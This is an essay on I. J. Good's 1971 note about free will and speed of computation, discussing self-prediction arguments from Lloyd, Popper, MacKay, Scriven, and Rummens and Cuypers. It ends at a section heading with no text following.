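# I. J. Good's "Free will and speed of computation" and the limits of self-prediction

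## Good's argument that a choice cannot be computed before it is made

I. J. Good's *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971), a three-page note in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, belongs to an old debate about free will. The puzzle is why a choice feels open to the person making it if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything anyone will ever do. A diner reading a menu may always have been going to order the soup, yet the soup and the salad both seem available until the moment of ordering. One answer is that the diner cannot work out the order any faster than by deliberating. The diner therefore doesn't know how the deliberation will end until it does, and that ignorance feels like openness. Good's title suggests this answer, though the full version comes from later writers.

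Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe, with perfect knowledge of its initial state and laws, could predict everything in it. Embedded predictability means that some system inside the universe, such as a very intelligent person or a very powerful computer, could do so. Rummens and Cuypers accept that determinism implies external predictability but deny that it implies embedded predictability.

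Here, a decider is any system, human or machine, that takes in a question and returns a choice after some computation. In self-prediction, a decider works out what it will choose before it has chosen. This is the special case of prediction from the inside where the predictor is also the system being predicted.

### The note and the dispute around it

Good was a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked under Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. By 1971 he had been writing about decisions and prediction for a decade. Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) includes "Amount of deciding and decisionary effort" (1961), "Two-way determinism" (1962) and, with Bernard Meltzer, "Two forms of the prediction paradox" (1965), published in the same journal as the 1971 note.

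Good's note was part of a dispute over the work of Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain. MacKay held that before a choice is made, no complete description of it exists that the chooser would be bound to accept. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans (1970), in *Free will in a mechanistic universe?*, tested that position against an imagined experiment in which a scientist predicts a subject's future brain state and tells the subject in advance. They concluded that one can assert free will for all agents in a mechanistic universe only by adopting "an unreasonably weak definition" of it. Good's note appeared in the journal's next issue, on pages 48 to 50. MacKay answered his critics that August, and Evans and Landsberg (1972), in *Free will in a mechanistic universe? An extension*, cited both Good and MacKay.

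Rummens and Cuypers, looking back on the dispute, cite Good's note for two points. The first is that defiance needs no special human faculty, since a programmer can easily make a computer that outputs 1 when it receives the forecast 0, and 0 when it receives the forecast 1. The second is that the relative speed of the predictor and the predicted system affects whether the prediction succeeds. Rummens and Cuypers also find this view in other writers of the period, but reject it as an explanation of why defiant agents escape prediction.

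Neither point is about what choosing feels like. The idea that we feel free because we do not yet know what we will do was under discussion at the time. John McDermott asked in the title of his 1972 reply to Landsberg and Evans whether he was free because he was aware of not yet knowing what he would do. The physicist Seth Lloyd published the version with a proof four decades after Good's note, citing Popper and MacKay but not Good. Good therefore deserves credit for bringing relative speed into the dispute, and Lloyd for the developed account of why a determined choice feels open.

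### The argument from speed

The argument has five steps.

1. Making a decision is a computation. It consists of many small operations, and each takes time.
2. Where no shorter route to the answer exists, anyone who wants to know the outcome for certain has to go through those operations or simulate them.
3. The agent has only its own hardware to run the simulation on. Simulating an operation costs at least as much as performing it, and usually more, because the simulator must also keep track of the state of the thing it simulates.
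4. So the agent's forecast arrives no earlier than the decision itself would have.
5. Until then the agent has no grounds for striking any of the live options off the list, and so they all seem open.

A numerical example illustrates the third and fourth steps of the argument. Suppose a decision takes 1,000,000 computational steps on hardware that performs 1,000,000 steps a second, so the agent decides in one second. If the agent tries to predict the decision by simulating itself on the same hardware, and each simulated step takes ten actual steps, the simulation needs 10,000,000 steps. It therefore takes ten seconds, nine seconds longer than making the decision.

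The agent could postpone the decision until it had run the simulation, so that the forecast came before the official choice. But the simulation would have to go through the entire deliberation, and would take ten seconds, ten times as long as deliberating directly. For nearly all of that time, the agent would know no more about what it would choose than an ordinary person making up their mind.

An outside machine that runs 100 times faster than the agent performs 100,000,000 steps a second, so it finishes the same 10,000,000-step simulation in 0.1 seconds, 0.9 seconds before the agent chooses. Any machine more than ten times as fast as the agent would also finish before the choice is made. The choice is fully determined, and a fast enough observer can predict it, but the agent cannot finish the simulation before choosing.

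The argument depends most heavily on two of its five steps. Step 2 holds only if no shorter route exists, and one does exist for many everyday choices. Step 5 is a claim about psychology, which arithmetic cannot establish. The middle of the argument is better supported and still appeals to computer scientists. For example, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, by Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum (2022), approaches the whole paradox through the consequences of limited resources, especially the time that computation takes.

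### Lloyd's theorem

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, replaces the arithmetic with proofs. He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer can in principle simulate those laws. The computer may be a quantum one, and it may include a module that makes random guesses, so the results do not depend on determinism. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no questions. Each decider then corresponds to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which receives a question and either returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, or runs forever without answering.

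The first result follows from Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a function f(d, k) gives decider d's answer to question k, or "fail" if d never answers. Any program that computed f would also solve the halting problem, so no program computes f. No general method can therefore establish whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone which one. If the method is allowed some errors, better algorithms can lower the failure rate, but any given algorithm still fails some of the time.

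Lloyd sees that this is a weak result about real choices, because it relies on unlimited time and people have deadlines. In his example, a dog must fight or flee, and it fights if it has not decided to flee by a certain moment. If having no answer by the deadline counts as "no", every decision is computable, since one can run the decider until the deadline and check whether it has answered "yes". Lloyd then asks how long it takes to compute the decision, adapting a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 in a founding paper of computational complexity theory.

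In a table with a row for every decider and a column for every question, each cell holds that decider's answer within the time limit T. (T is a number of computational steps, and it may grow with the length of the input.) The rows and columns are numbered, so each decider shares its number with a question. If a method f could fill in any cell within time T, one could build a new decider, g, that answers question k by using f to find decider k's answer to question k and returning the opposite. Flipping an answer takes almost no time, so in Lloyd's sketch g also finishes within time T and has its own row in the table. The entry where g's row meets the column with g's number must be f(g, g), because f is always right, but it must also be the opposite of f(g, g), because of how g works. This is a contradiction, so no such f exists. Any general method for finding out what deciders decide within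 time T must therefore sometimes take longer than T.

Lloyd then gives the decider a second input, which can hold a description of any decider, including itself. When it holds the decider's own description, the same reasoning shows that a decider with no time limit must sometimes fail to answer questions about its own future decisions, and that a time-limited one cannot always answer them within its limit. Lloyd summarizes this by saying that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

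The diagonal proof does not fully support that last sentence. It establishes that every general method of prediction is too slow for at least some deciders and some questions. Its example is an unusual decider, built to contradict the very method that is forecasting it. The proof does not imply that a diner's choice of soup is a hard case, or that every self-simulation must run slower than the act it simulates. In an ordinary case, the reason to expect the slowdown is the overhead in the numerical example, which is an engineering fact about simulators. Lloyd notes that some decisions are predictable, though no procedure can sort them from the rest beforehand. Elsewhere he writes without qualification that one cannot short-cut the decision-making process, which is true of decision-making in general but not of many individual decisions.

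The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so it is consistent with a fast outside machine predicting the choice. In the example, the observer does ten times as much work as the agent and still finishes first. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than real time and presents the "hard thought-out decision as a fait accompli". He finds this demoralising, but it contradicts none of his results, because the decider still doesn't know the decision even if a neuroscientist with a good enough scanner already does.

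Outside observers face a limit of their own. David Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proved that no physical computer can be guaranteed to correctly predict in advance the future of every system outside it, even if the computer is infinitely fast and is given the system's state.

Lloyd ends with a test that a decider administers to itself. It has four questions:

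1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd says that a system that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat qualifies as a decider, but it does not pass the test because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. A smartphone's operating system comes much closer, since it allocates memory and processing time to its own operations as well as to everything else. Lloyd thinks it meets the criteria, and he adds that a system can do so without being conscious in any human sense. The four questions do not settle whether an operating system believes anything.

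Lloyd's claim that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying holds only if the fourth, which he calls a check, means "can I predict every one of my decisions?" Someone who can predict most of their decisions can say so truthfully without contradicting any theorem.

### Habits and shortcuts

Lloyd gives an example of this from his own life. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length and then order the same thing every time, a half portion of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. He reports that until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, even though his wife knew all along what he would order.

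She predicted Lloyd's order with a rule, "he always has the rellenos", rather than by simulating his brain. The rule takes a moment to apply and was right every time. Lloyd could have applied it to himself, so his lunch order was not a case in which self-prediction is slower than choice, and general theorems about methods of prediction do not apply to it. In *Amounts of free will*, Stephen Wolfram proposes that the amount of free will in a decision depends on how much computation it takes to reach, and he suspects that unconscious choices are often little more than memory lookups.

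A defender of the speed argument can reply that using a shortcut is itself a way of deciding. Suppose Lloyd had remembered his habit at the door, thought, "I'll be having the rellenos, then," and closed the menu at that point. Remembering would have been a quick decision rather than a forecast of a later one, and he would not have known its outcome before he made it. On this view, every choice comes at the end of some process, and the agent cannot know the choice before the process it is actually using finishes.

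The reply works when the agent acts on the shortcut. It does not cover the case where Lloyd remembers his habit, predicts that he will order the rellenos, reads the whole menu with an open mind anyway, and orders them. His prediction took little computation, and it correctly gave the outcome of a real deliberation before that deliberation began. People do this often enough. Someone may know that they will turn down a job offer and still spend the weekend thinking it over. Another problem with the reply is that if whatever settles the matter counts as the decision, then "no agent knows its choice before deciding" becomes close to true by definition and no longer depends on facts about computing speed.

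The lunch at Josie's is also a problem for step 5. The choice felt open to Lloyd although he could easily have predicted it. He hadn't done so because he was reading the menu and not thinking about his own record. The feeling of openness seems to go with not having predicted one's own choice, and a shortage of computing time is only one possible reason for that. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, offered an explanation that does not depend on speed. A deterministic mechanism can make its choices by first listing options, using a theory that treats each of them as possible, and then picking the one with the best apparent consequences. McCarthy proposed that the sensation of free will comes from the agent's ability to introspect on the stage at which the options have been listed. This fits the lunches well, because the menu would have given Lloyd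 a dozen dishes he could order however fast he could think.

The two explanations are compatible. McCarthy's explains why the agent sees several options at all, and the speed argument explains why, in a hard decision, the agent cannot narrow them to one by calculating beforehand which it will choose. *The Ammann Hypothesis*, a forum post that describes free will as a failure of self-prediction, suggests how the two might be combined. In its account, a brain that predicts the world will also try to predict its own actions, but it will do so imperfectly and therefore remain somewhat uncertain about them, and the person may call that uncertainty free will.

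### From "I cannot foresee my choice" to "I am free"

The speed argument supports the first of these statements, with the exceptions just described, but not the second. Several writers have confused the two. According to the encyclopedia entry *Self-Prediction*, some philosophers took the impossibility of knowing certain decisions in advance as a refutation of determinism. That inference fails in the numerical example, where each of the agent's 1,000,000 steps follows from the one before by fixed rules, but the agent still has no way to reach the end early.

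A milder version accepts determinism and claims that unpredictability is all the freedom anyone needs. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili argued roughly this when he wrote of our inability to model every neuron in another person's brain: "That is what gives you free will." The reply in Why Evolution Is True's *Jim Al-Khalili mistakes unpredictability for free will* (2013) was that there is still only one future, and we merely cannot predict it. That reply is correct against the claim that ignorance by itself makes a choice free. A program that searches for large prime numbers may have no faster way to reach its next result than to keep calculating, and nobody thinks this makes it free. Foresight doesn't take freedom away either, since a parent who knows immediately that they would pull their child out of the path of a car is no less free.

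Some draw a more modest and more defensible conclusion from the argument. If the outcome cannot be reached without the deliberation, then the deliberation is part of what brings the outcome about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Ultimate Source* argues similarly that one cannot compute the future without computing the present along the way. The essay also says this will not satisfy philosophers who hold that a person must be the ultimate source of a decision, with nothing earlier fixing it. Speed of computation has no bearing on that demand, as Lloyd accepts. A compatibilist, who thinks freedom and determinism can both be real, may take his theorems to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist, who thinks they cannot, may take them to explain why the illusion of freedom is so convincing.

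## Popper's predictor and MacKay's brain forecast

Two arguments earlier than Good's concern what an agent can know about itself rather than how long a choice takes to compute, so they would still apply to an agent with a faster processor. The philosopher Karl Popper published the first in 1950, in a pair of articles on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. Donald MacKay, whose work set off the dispute that Good joined, made the second by applying Popper's point to a forecast based on the state of a person's brain.

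### Popper's three arguments

Popper wanted to show that even a world obeying classical physics contains things that nobody inside it can predict. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, describes Popper's "predictors" as classical calculating machines with finite resources that must each predict a finite physical system to a stated precision. Popper argued that some of these tasks are impossible for every predictor, and that no predictor can fully predict its own future states. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments for this in the articles.

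One difficulty is that a machine cannot finish recording everything it does, because making the record is one of the things it has to record. A diarist who resolves to write down every action, including the writing, never catches up for the same reason.

The machine also cannot hold enough information about itself. Suppose it consists of 1,000 two-way switches whose settings follow no pattern. Storing a list of those settings would take all 1,000 switches, leaving no room for the laws of physics or for any calculation. Someone outside could supply the missing facts, but the machine would have to store them, which would reset some of the switches they describe.

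The last argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether it will be able to say, at some later time, if the information it then holds is consistent. The computer can never decide whether that information is consistent. Popper inferred that it also cannot predict whether it will be able to answer, even though this prediction concerns a physical event, the computer's own future output. Takács cites this use of Gödel's theorem as Popper's argument that self-prediction is impossible.

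Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor need not consider Gödel's question. An engineer could build one that answers every purely mathematical question with an error message, and the machine could predict that message. Their reply seems right. Popper needed a physical event that the machine could not predict, but whether a machine prints an answer by noon depends on a finite number of steps, like the decision of Lloyd's dog with its deadline.

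They set the other two arguments aside because both concern limits on a predictor's knowledge, and they want a result that holds for a predictor without such limits. The obstacles are still real for people and computers, which are finite, but they block only a complete account of the machine's present state. Few forecasts of a choice need one, and Lloyd's wife predicted his lunches without it. A program can also contain a full copy of its own code, and Lloyd's theorem about self-prediction depends on giving a decider a copy of its own code. But Popper's machine can't finish its description because it has to record its current state, including the record itself.

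Fink doubts even the claim about complete self-prediction. Popper seems to have pictured a series of provisional predictions, each allowing for the effects of the one before, and none final. But in classical physics a disturbance obeys the same laws as everything else and can be calculated. Fink therefore suggests, as a fallible intuition, that a powerful enough method might find a prediction that already includes its own effects.

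Popper comes closest to Good when he argues that a machine's data about itself are always slightly out of date. Good's agent, however, has the data but runs out of time to process them, while Popper's machine lacks correct data. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper says, without mentioning speed, that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict "its own future results" by scientific methods. "Results" is narrower than "states", and it suits Popper's target in that book, the idea that one can predict the course of history. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he again used the impossibility of self-prediction, this time against what he called "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that the world is predictable from within.

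Popper also concluded that anyone who wants to predict the members of a society of predictors has to stay outside it. A predictor that cannot foresee its own states cannot work out how it will disturb the things it studies, so it has to keep the disturbance negligibly small. It can do that with a planet, but not with a second predictor that is studying it in return, because predictors work by amplifying weak signals.

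### MacKay's forecast

MacKay's version began at the Ratio Club, a group of scientists, including Alan Turing, who met at the National Hospital in London to discuss the mechanics of the brain. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, quotes MacKay's recollection of presenting a paradox there, probably in 1952, about an imaginary "cerebroscope" that displays any part of a living brain. If a person uses it to watch their own visual system, the picture changes that system's activity, which then changes the picture, like the feedback that makes a microphone howl in front of its own loudspeaker. Replacing the picture with a written report solves the problem for vision, but not for a report that lists what the person believes, because believing the report adds to the list.

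MacKay used this against a familiar argument, which Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, quotes from MacKay's 1960 article in *Mind*. According to that argument, if physical processes fix my decisions, then a fully informed observer of my brain could know what I will choose before I choose it, and my impression of freedom is an illusion due to ignorance. Many defenders of free will answer that the brain is not fully deterministic. MacKay thought this answer was a mistake and granted determinism for the sake of argument. His reasoning, using his own example of a choice between porridge and prunes, goes as follows.

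1. Nobody's beliefs can change without some change in their brain.
2. Before breakfast, a scientist records the complete state of a hotel guest's brain without disturbing it, and correctly calculates that the guest will choose porridge.
3. The recorded state does not include a belief in this forecast, because the guest has not seen it.
4. If the scientist shows the guest the forecast and the guest believes it, the guest's brain is no longer in the recorded state.
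5. The calculation therefore starts from a state that the guest is no longer in, and gives the guest no grounds for expecting porridge.

Step 5 removes the grounds for the forecast but doesn't make it false, since the guest may still have the porridge. It is also not enough that talking to people affects their brains. As Coghill notes, a remark about the weather does that too, without changing what the guest has for breakfast. The forecast matters because it is about the choice the guest is making. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay writes that a prediction offered to us in this way becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act", and he credits Popper with the basic logical point.

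This is why MacKay held that no complete description of the choice binds the guest beforehand. A binding description would be one that the guest would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve. MacKay called the absence of such a description logical indeterminacy. It does not depend on speed, because however fast the scientist calculates, the record goes out of date when the guest believes it. Coghill therefore lists Good's note among the criticisms that missed MacKay's point, saying that it equated logical indeterminacy with speed of computation.

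### A forecast adjusted in advance

MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, accepts that the scientist can sometimes allow for the effect of the forecast. If reading a report on the guest's breathing will excite the guest enough to quicken it, the scientist can work out the effect beforehand and write down the faster rate. MacKay denies that this works for the part of the brain that is waiting to take in the report, because an accurate report would have to describe that part as already in the state that only reading the report can produce. Elsewhere he says that the scientist would face an endless regress, because each allowance would change the report's effects and so require a further allowance.

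The scientist can sometimes avoid the regress, which arises from correcting one draft after another. To forecast only whether the guest will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast, the scientist can calculate what the guest would do after reading each of the two possible messages. If the guest would choose porridge on reading "porridge", the scientist can show that message and be right. A guest bent on defying forecasts would falsify both messages. It is much harder to find a complete description of the guest's brain that would be accurate after the guest read it, but this difficulty does not show that no such description exists.

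A listener, Major C. W. Hume, suggested another solution. The scientist could calculate that an awkward guest who hears "porridge" will choose prunes, privately predict prunes, and say "porridge". MacKay answered that the guest ought not to believe what the scientist says, and that the private prediction would no longer be valid if the scientist disclosed it. This answer is fair, because Hume's scientist succeeds only by misleading the guest.

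MacKay had a better reply to the honest adjusted forecast. Suppose the scientist has arranged things so that the guest will choose porridge if the guest believes the message "porridge". MacKay conceded that the guest would be correct to believe the message. But the guest would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, because the forecast would then fail. A forecast has what MacKay called an unconditional claim to the guest's assent only if the guest would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it, and this one meets only the first condition.

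That works for a guest whose breakfast depends on whether he believes the forecast, but many choices don't depend on belief in this way. Coghill says that at hotels he always has the full English breakfast without beans. If a scientist told him so in advance, he would believe it, and if he didn't believe it, he would presumably still leave the beans. A forecast of "no beans" is then correct whether or not he believes it, even though declining beans is as voluntary as anything people do. MacKay could say that Coghill still has the power to take the beans. Perhaps he does, but then the argument for his freedom rests on that power and no longer on what he should believe about the forecast.

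In a 1978 exchange with MacKay, the philosopher William Hasker considered a forecast that includes the guest's belief in it: "you will choose porridge, and you will believe this". If the guest disbelieves this forecast, it is false. MacKay took this as confirmation that the guest remains free. Hasker replied that no forecast of this kind could pass MacKay's second test for any believer, free or not, so its failure is a tautology and shows nothing about the guest. Coghill suspects that MacKay never fully grasped the force of this objection, which looks like the most damaging one to the adjusted case.

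### Can a forecast be true for some people and not for others?

MacKay held that "the truth" is something anyone would be right to believe. The scientist's secret forecast fails that standard, because the guest would be wrong to believe it. So MacKay called it "valid" for detached observers and refused to call it true. He compared this to relativity in physics, but denied that he was making truth a matter of opinion.

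Within months of the *Mind* article, C. J. F. Williams objected that some plainly true statements have the same feature. One example is "Smith is mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday". Smith cannot believe this without contradiction, since accepting that it isn't Tuesday would end the mistake, but the statement is still true for everybody. MacKay replied that Smith can later recognise having been mistaken all along, whereas the guest was never in error. The cases do differ in this way, but Williams's example still contradicts the definition of truth.

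Williams also argued that the obstacle is causal, not logical. The guest's knowledge of the forecast upsets it only because the scientist's data include the fact that the guest doesn't know it. If an astrologer could predict the guest's breakfast from the stars, the guest could hear the forecast without changing the data.

In 1971 J. W. N. Watkins, who accepted MacKay's conclusion about free choice but disliked the relativism, proposed making the scientist's forecast conditional: if nobody tells the guest about it, and nothing else interferes, the guest will choose porridge. Everyone, including the guest, can accept that statement. Fink finds this reconstruction convincing. MacKay did not accept it, but in his reply that year, which Coghill quotes, he conceded that the guest has no reason to deny that distant observers hold a correct prediction, and that a guest who claimed the power to falsify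 their secret expectations "would be deluding himself".

Suppose the scientist seals the forecast in an envelope and leaves it on the breakfast table. The guest can reasonably believe that the forecast is correct without knowing what it says. Norman calls this an "epistemic blank cheque", and points out that the scientist cannot tell the guest what the forecast says without removing the guest's entitlement to believe it. MacKay inferred that the guest is not ignorant of anything. It is more natural to say that the guest does not know what is in the envelope, and that opening it before breakfast may make the forecast wrong. Fink similarly concludes that a choice is open because the chooser lacks knowledge, and that there is no separate logical indeterminacy.

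P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans first criticized MacKay in 1970, and in a second article in 1972 they criticized his standard of truth. As Rummens and Cuypers explain the problem, MacKay requires a true prediction to stay true whether or not the agent hears it or believes it. But what people hear and believe helps to cause what they do. The standard therefore requires an action not to depend on some of its own causes, and hardly any statement about a future choice could meet it. We do not require this of other statements. "The kettle will boil at eight" is true if the kettle boils at eight, even if someone who heard it could have pulled out the plug. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Evans and Landsberg showed that MacKay's notion of truth begs the question he set out to answer. They also write that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1971) and the two articles by Landsberg and Evans showed convincingly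 that MacKay's attempt to reconcile freedom with determinism fails.

MacKay published another reply in 1973, directly after an article in which L. W. DeWitt claimed that the theory contradicted itself. MacKay defended logical indeterminacy for the rest of his life. Coghill thinks MacKay easily answered several critics, including DeWitt, because they had misread him, but the objection to MacKay's standard of truth does not rest on a misreading.

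### From a forecast that does not bind to a free choice

Even if no forecast binds the guest, it does not follow that the guest is free. MacKay reached that conclusion partly through his definition of freedom. In Coghill's account of it, an agent is free if the decision will not be made unless the agent makes it, the agent is in a position to make it, no complete specification of the outcome exists that the agent would be correct to accept as inevitable, and the agent could falsify any prediction of it that came to light. Someone who thinks freedom requires more than one physically possible future will reject this definition, and the forecast gives them no reason to change their mind.

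MacKay's argument is hard to apply to machines. He told Hume that the logic of the situation could be set up in a computer program, but that a computer handles only the symbols of beliefs, while persons believe. He may be right about computers, but then the guest's freedom depends on being a person, which the argument about the forecast assumed from the start. Rummens and Cuypers add that an accurate forecast need not reduce anyone's freedom, as when someone predicts that I will help my neighbour fix a shed and I see no good reason not to.

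Coghill is sympathetic to MacKay but finds a fault in his reasoning. Let B be the recorded state of the guest's brain and A the choice of porridge. Determinism supports the statement "necessarily, if B then A", but not "if B, then A is necessary". Confusing the two is known as the modal fallacy. For example, necessarily, if someone is a bachelor then he is unmarried, but it doesn't follow that a particular bachelor could never have married. Coghill argues that MacKay needs porridge to be inevitable for the scientist but not for the guest. The conditional statement is true for both of them, but it doesn't make porridge inevitable for either.

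MacKay may be able to answer this objection. As Coghill recognises, MacKay used "inevitable" to describe events like a sunset, which happen whatever anybody thinks about them. In that sense breakfast is not inevitable for the guest, and MacKay commits no fallacy. But breakfast and the sunset then differ in an ordinary causal way, since the guest's thoughts help to cause breakfast and have no effect on the sunset. A determinist can accept that without considering forecasts.

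Coghill's own repair uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. In one, the scientist keeps quiet, and the guest is in state B and therefore eats porridge. In the other, the scientist speaks and the guest is not in state B, so nothing about breakfast follows from the rule "if B then A". Coghill infers that porridge and prunes are both possible in this second world, and that the guest's future is open even though determinism holds.

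The inference is invalid. In the second world the guest is in a different state, C, and if determinism holds there too, C fixes the choice just as B did. The rule about B fails to predict the choice only because it does not apply to a guest in state C. Coghill's later chapter on conversation points to the same difficulty. Following MacKay, he imagines two people who can each inspect the other's brain. Neither can get a complete account of the pair, because it would have to include an account of their own brain. A third scientist who talks to neither of them could still, in principle, know the whole system and predict what it will do. That scientist could watch the guest read the forecast, record state C, and say what the guest will have for breakfast.

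## Predictions that the agent can defy

No forecast could bind MacKay's hotel guest, but the guest might still have done what the forecast said. An agent that acts to prove forecasts wrong raises a harder problem, because every prediction it receives comes out false, even if the agent is a simple machine and the laws of nature fix its every move. In this paradox of predictability, the action seems predictable in principle, yet nobody can correctly tell the agent what it will do. The paradox matters for Good's argument because several writers, reportedly including Good, explained it by how fast the predictor and the agent calculate.

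### Scriven's proof

A predictor might try to avoid the problem by keeping quiet. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that silence does not always help. He imagined a predictor who has to infer someone's choice from a body of information, under three conditions:

1. The chooser picks rationally among at least two options and is able to take any of them.
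2. The chooser is contrapredictive, which means that proving the predictor wrong matters more to the chooser than any difference between the options.
3. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies about the choice before having to choose.

As an example of the second condition, suppose a guest values porridge at 10, prunes at 7 and surprising the predictor at 5. If the predictor expects porridge, prunes are worth 12 to the guest, who therefore chooses them. If the surprise were worth only 2, prunes would be worth 9 and the guest would choose porridge anyway.

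Suppose the predictor's information implies that the guest will choose porridge. A rational predictor will then predict porridge. The guest has the same information, works out that the predictor expects porridge, and takes the prunes. This contradicts the supposition, so the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. Scriven thought this result stronger than the familiar point that announcing a prediction can spoil it. A predictor can avoid that problem by keeping the prediction secret, but secrecy doesn't help here because the information doesn't imply a correct prediction.

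A third person watching the other two might predict that the guest will do the opposite of whatever the predictor expects. Scriven replied that this fails if the guest also knows what the third person knows and wants to defy that person too. He conceded that the number of predictors a chooser can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options. If one predictor says porridge and another says prunes, a guest with only those two options must prove one of them right.

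Scriven thought that one could explain the choice exactly afterwards, and he did not conclude that it has no cause. He rejected only the idea that determinism makes everything predictable. Like Good after him, he noted that a computer could be contrapredictive too, so the proof applies to more than the human behaviour named in his title.

### Whether both sides can finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out that Scriven gives the chooser enough time to calculate but also needs the predictor to have enough, since a prediction that fails for lack of time shows nothing about what is predictable in principle. But how much each has to calculate depends on the other, because the predictor has to foresee the result of the chooser's calculation and the chooser has to duplicate the predictor's. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts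 of calculation would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

Suppose each side can finish only if it performs at least one more step than the other. Against a predictor with 1,000,000 steps, the chooser needs 1,000,001, but then the predictor needs 1,000,002. Either side can win with a big enough computer, but both cannot finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds because the chooser never finds out what to defy. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess.

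The premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" can mean either that each side could outdo any given opponent or that both could finish against each other. Scriven's proof depends on the second meaning. Lewis and Richardson concede that for every predictor there is some chooser it cannot predict, but Scriven wanted a chooser that no possible predictor could predict.

Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser who can postpone the choice for as long as the calculation takes. Such a chooser would be unpredictable, but if a chooser can have unlimited time, so can a predictor. Both would then calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

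### The equations of the paradox

The dispute about time arises because Scriven's chooser has to work out the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers avoid it by having the predictor reveal the prediction. In their example, the predictor must say at time t1 how a voter will vote in a referendum at a later time t2. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each of which is either 0 or 1. The prediction is a physical event, such as printing a digit on a slip of paper. To succeed, the predictor must achieve

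P = A.

The voter sees the slip and has a contrapredictive mechanism, so

A = not-P.

Together these give

P = not-P,

which has no solution. If the predictor prints 0, the voter chooses 1, and if it prints 1, the voter chooses 0. Rummens and Cuypers allow the predictor perfect information and unlimited computing power, but neither can solve an equation that has no solution.

Everything that happens is still determined. Suppose the predictor is a machine that prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. It prints 0 at t1, and the voter reads it and chooses 1 at t2. Anyone who knows the set-up can work this out beforehand, and so can the machine. But the machine cannot print the correct prediction, because if it printed 1, the voter would choose 0. An observer outside the universe can correctly predict 1.

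Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. Let U0 be the initial state of the universe. The laws of nature fix both the inside predictor's prediction, P = g(U0), and the agent's action, A = h(U0). The outside observer's prediction, P\*, is a third unknown, and the equation P\* = A gives it a value. For the predictor inside the universe, P = A is an extra constraint on two quantities that the laws have already fixed, and nothing guarantees that they are equal. In their view, Scriven missed this distinction. The information can imply what the agent will do even though no predictor inside the universe can deliver that conclusion without making it false.

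The agent cannot defy the outside observer in the same way. P\* is whatever the agent does, so an agent that did the opposite of P\* would have to satisfy A = not-A, which is impossible.

More generally, if the action depends on the prediction by some rule f, a correct prediction must satisfy P = f(P). A prediction that does so is self-consistent, because it remains true after the agent has learned of it. With two options there are four possible rules:

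| The agent's rule | Action on hearing 0 | Action on hearing 1 | Self-consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always conform | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Always defy | 1 | 0 | None |
| Choose 0 regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose 1 regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rummens and Cuypers describe the agent that always conforms as an exceptional case and say that such equations generally have no solution. That is too strong, since with two options only the rule of defiance allows no self-consistent prediction. With three options, 19 of the 27 possible rules allow at least one.

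Elections are a more realistic example. Scriven discusses Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct, exact forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. Suppose publishing a forecast of x percent for a candidate produces a vote of 66 − 0.2x percent. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, because the vote would be 54, but a forecast of 55 would be right. Scriven replied that this method can fail when voters react to who is forecast to win. If any forecast above 50 percent produces a vote of 47, and any other forecast produces a vote of 52, no published forecast can be right.

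The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a "book of life" that correctly tells a person's whole story even though that person reads it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist, but only in a universe where every prediction the person reads happens to be self-consistent.

### The case against explanations by speed

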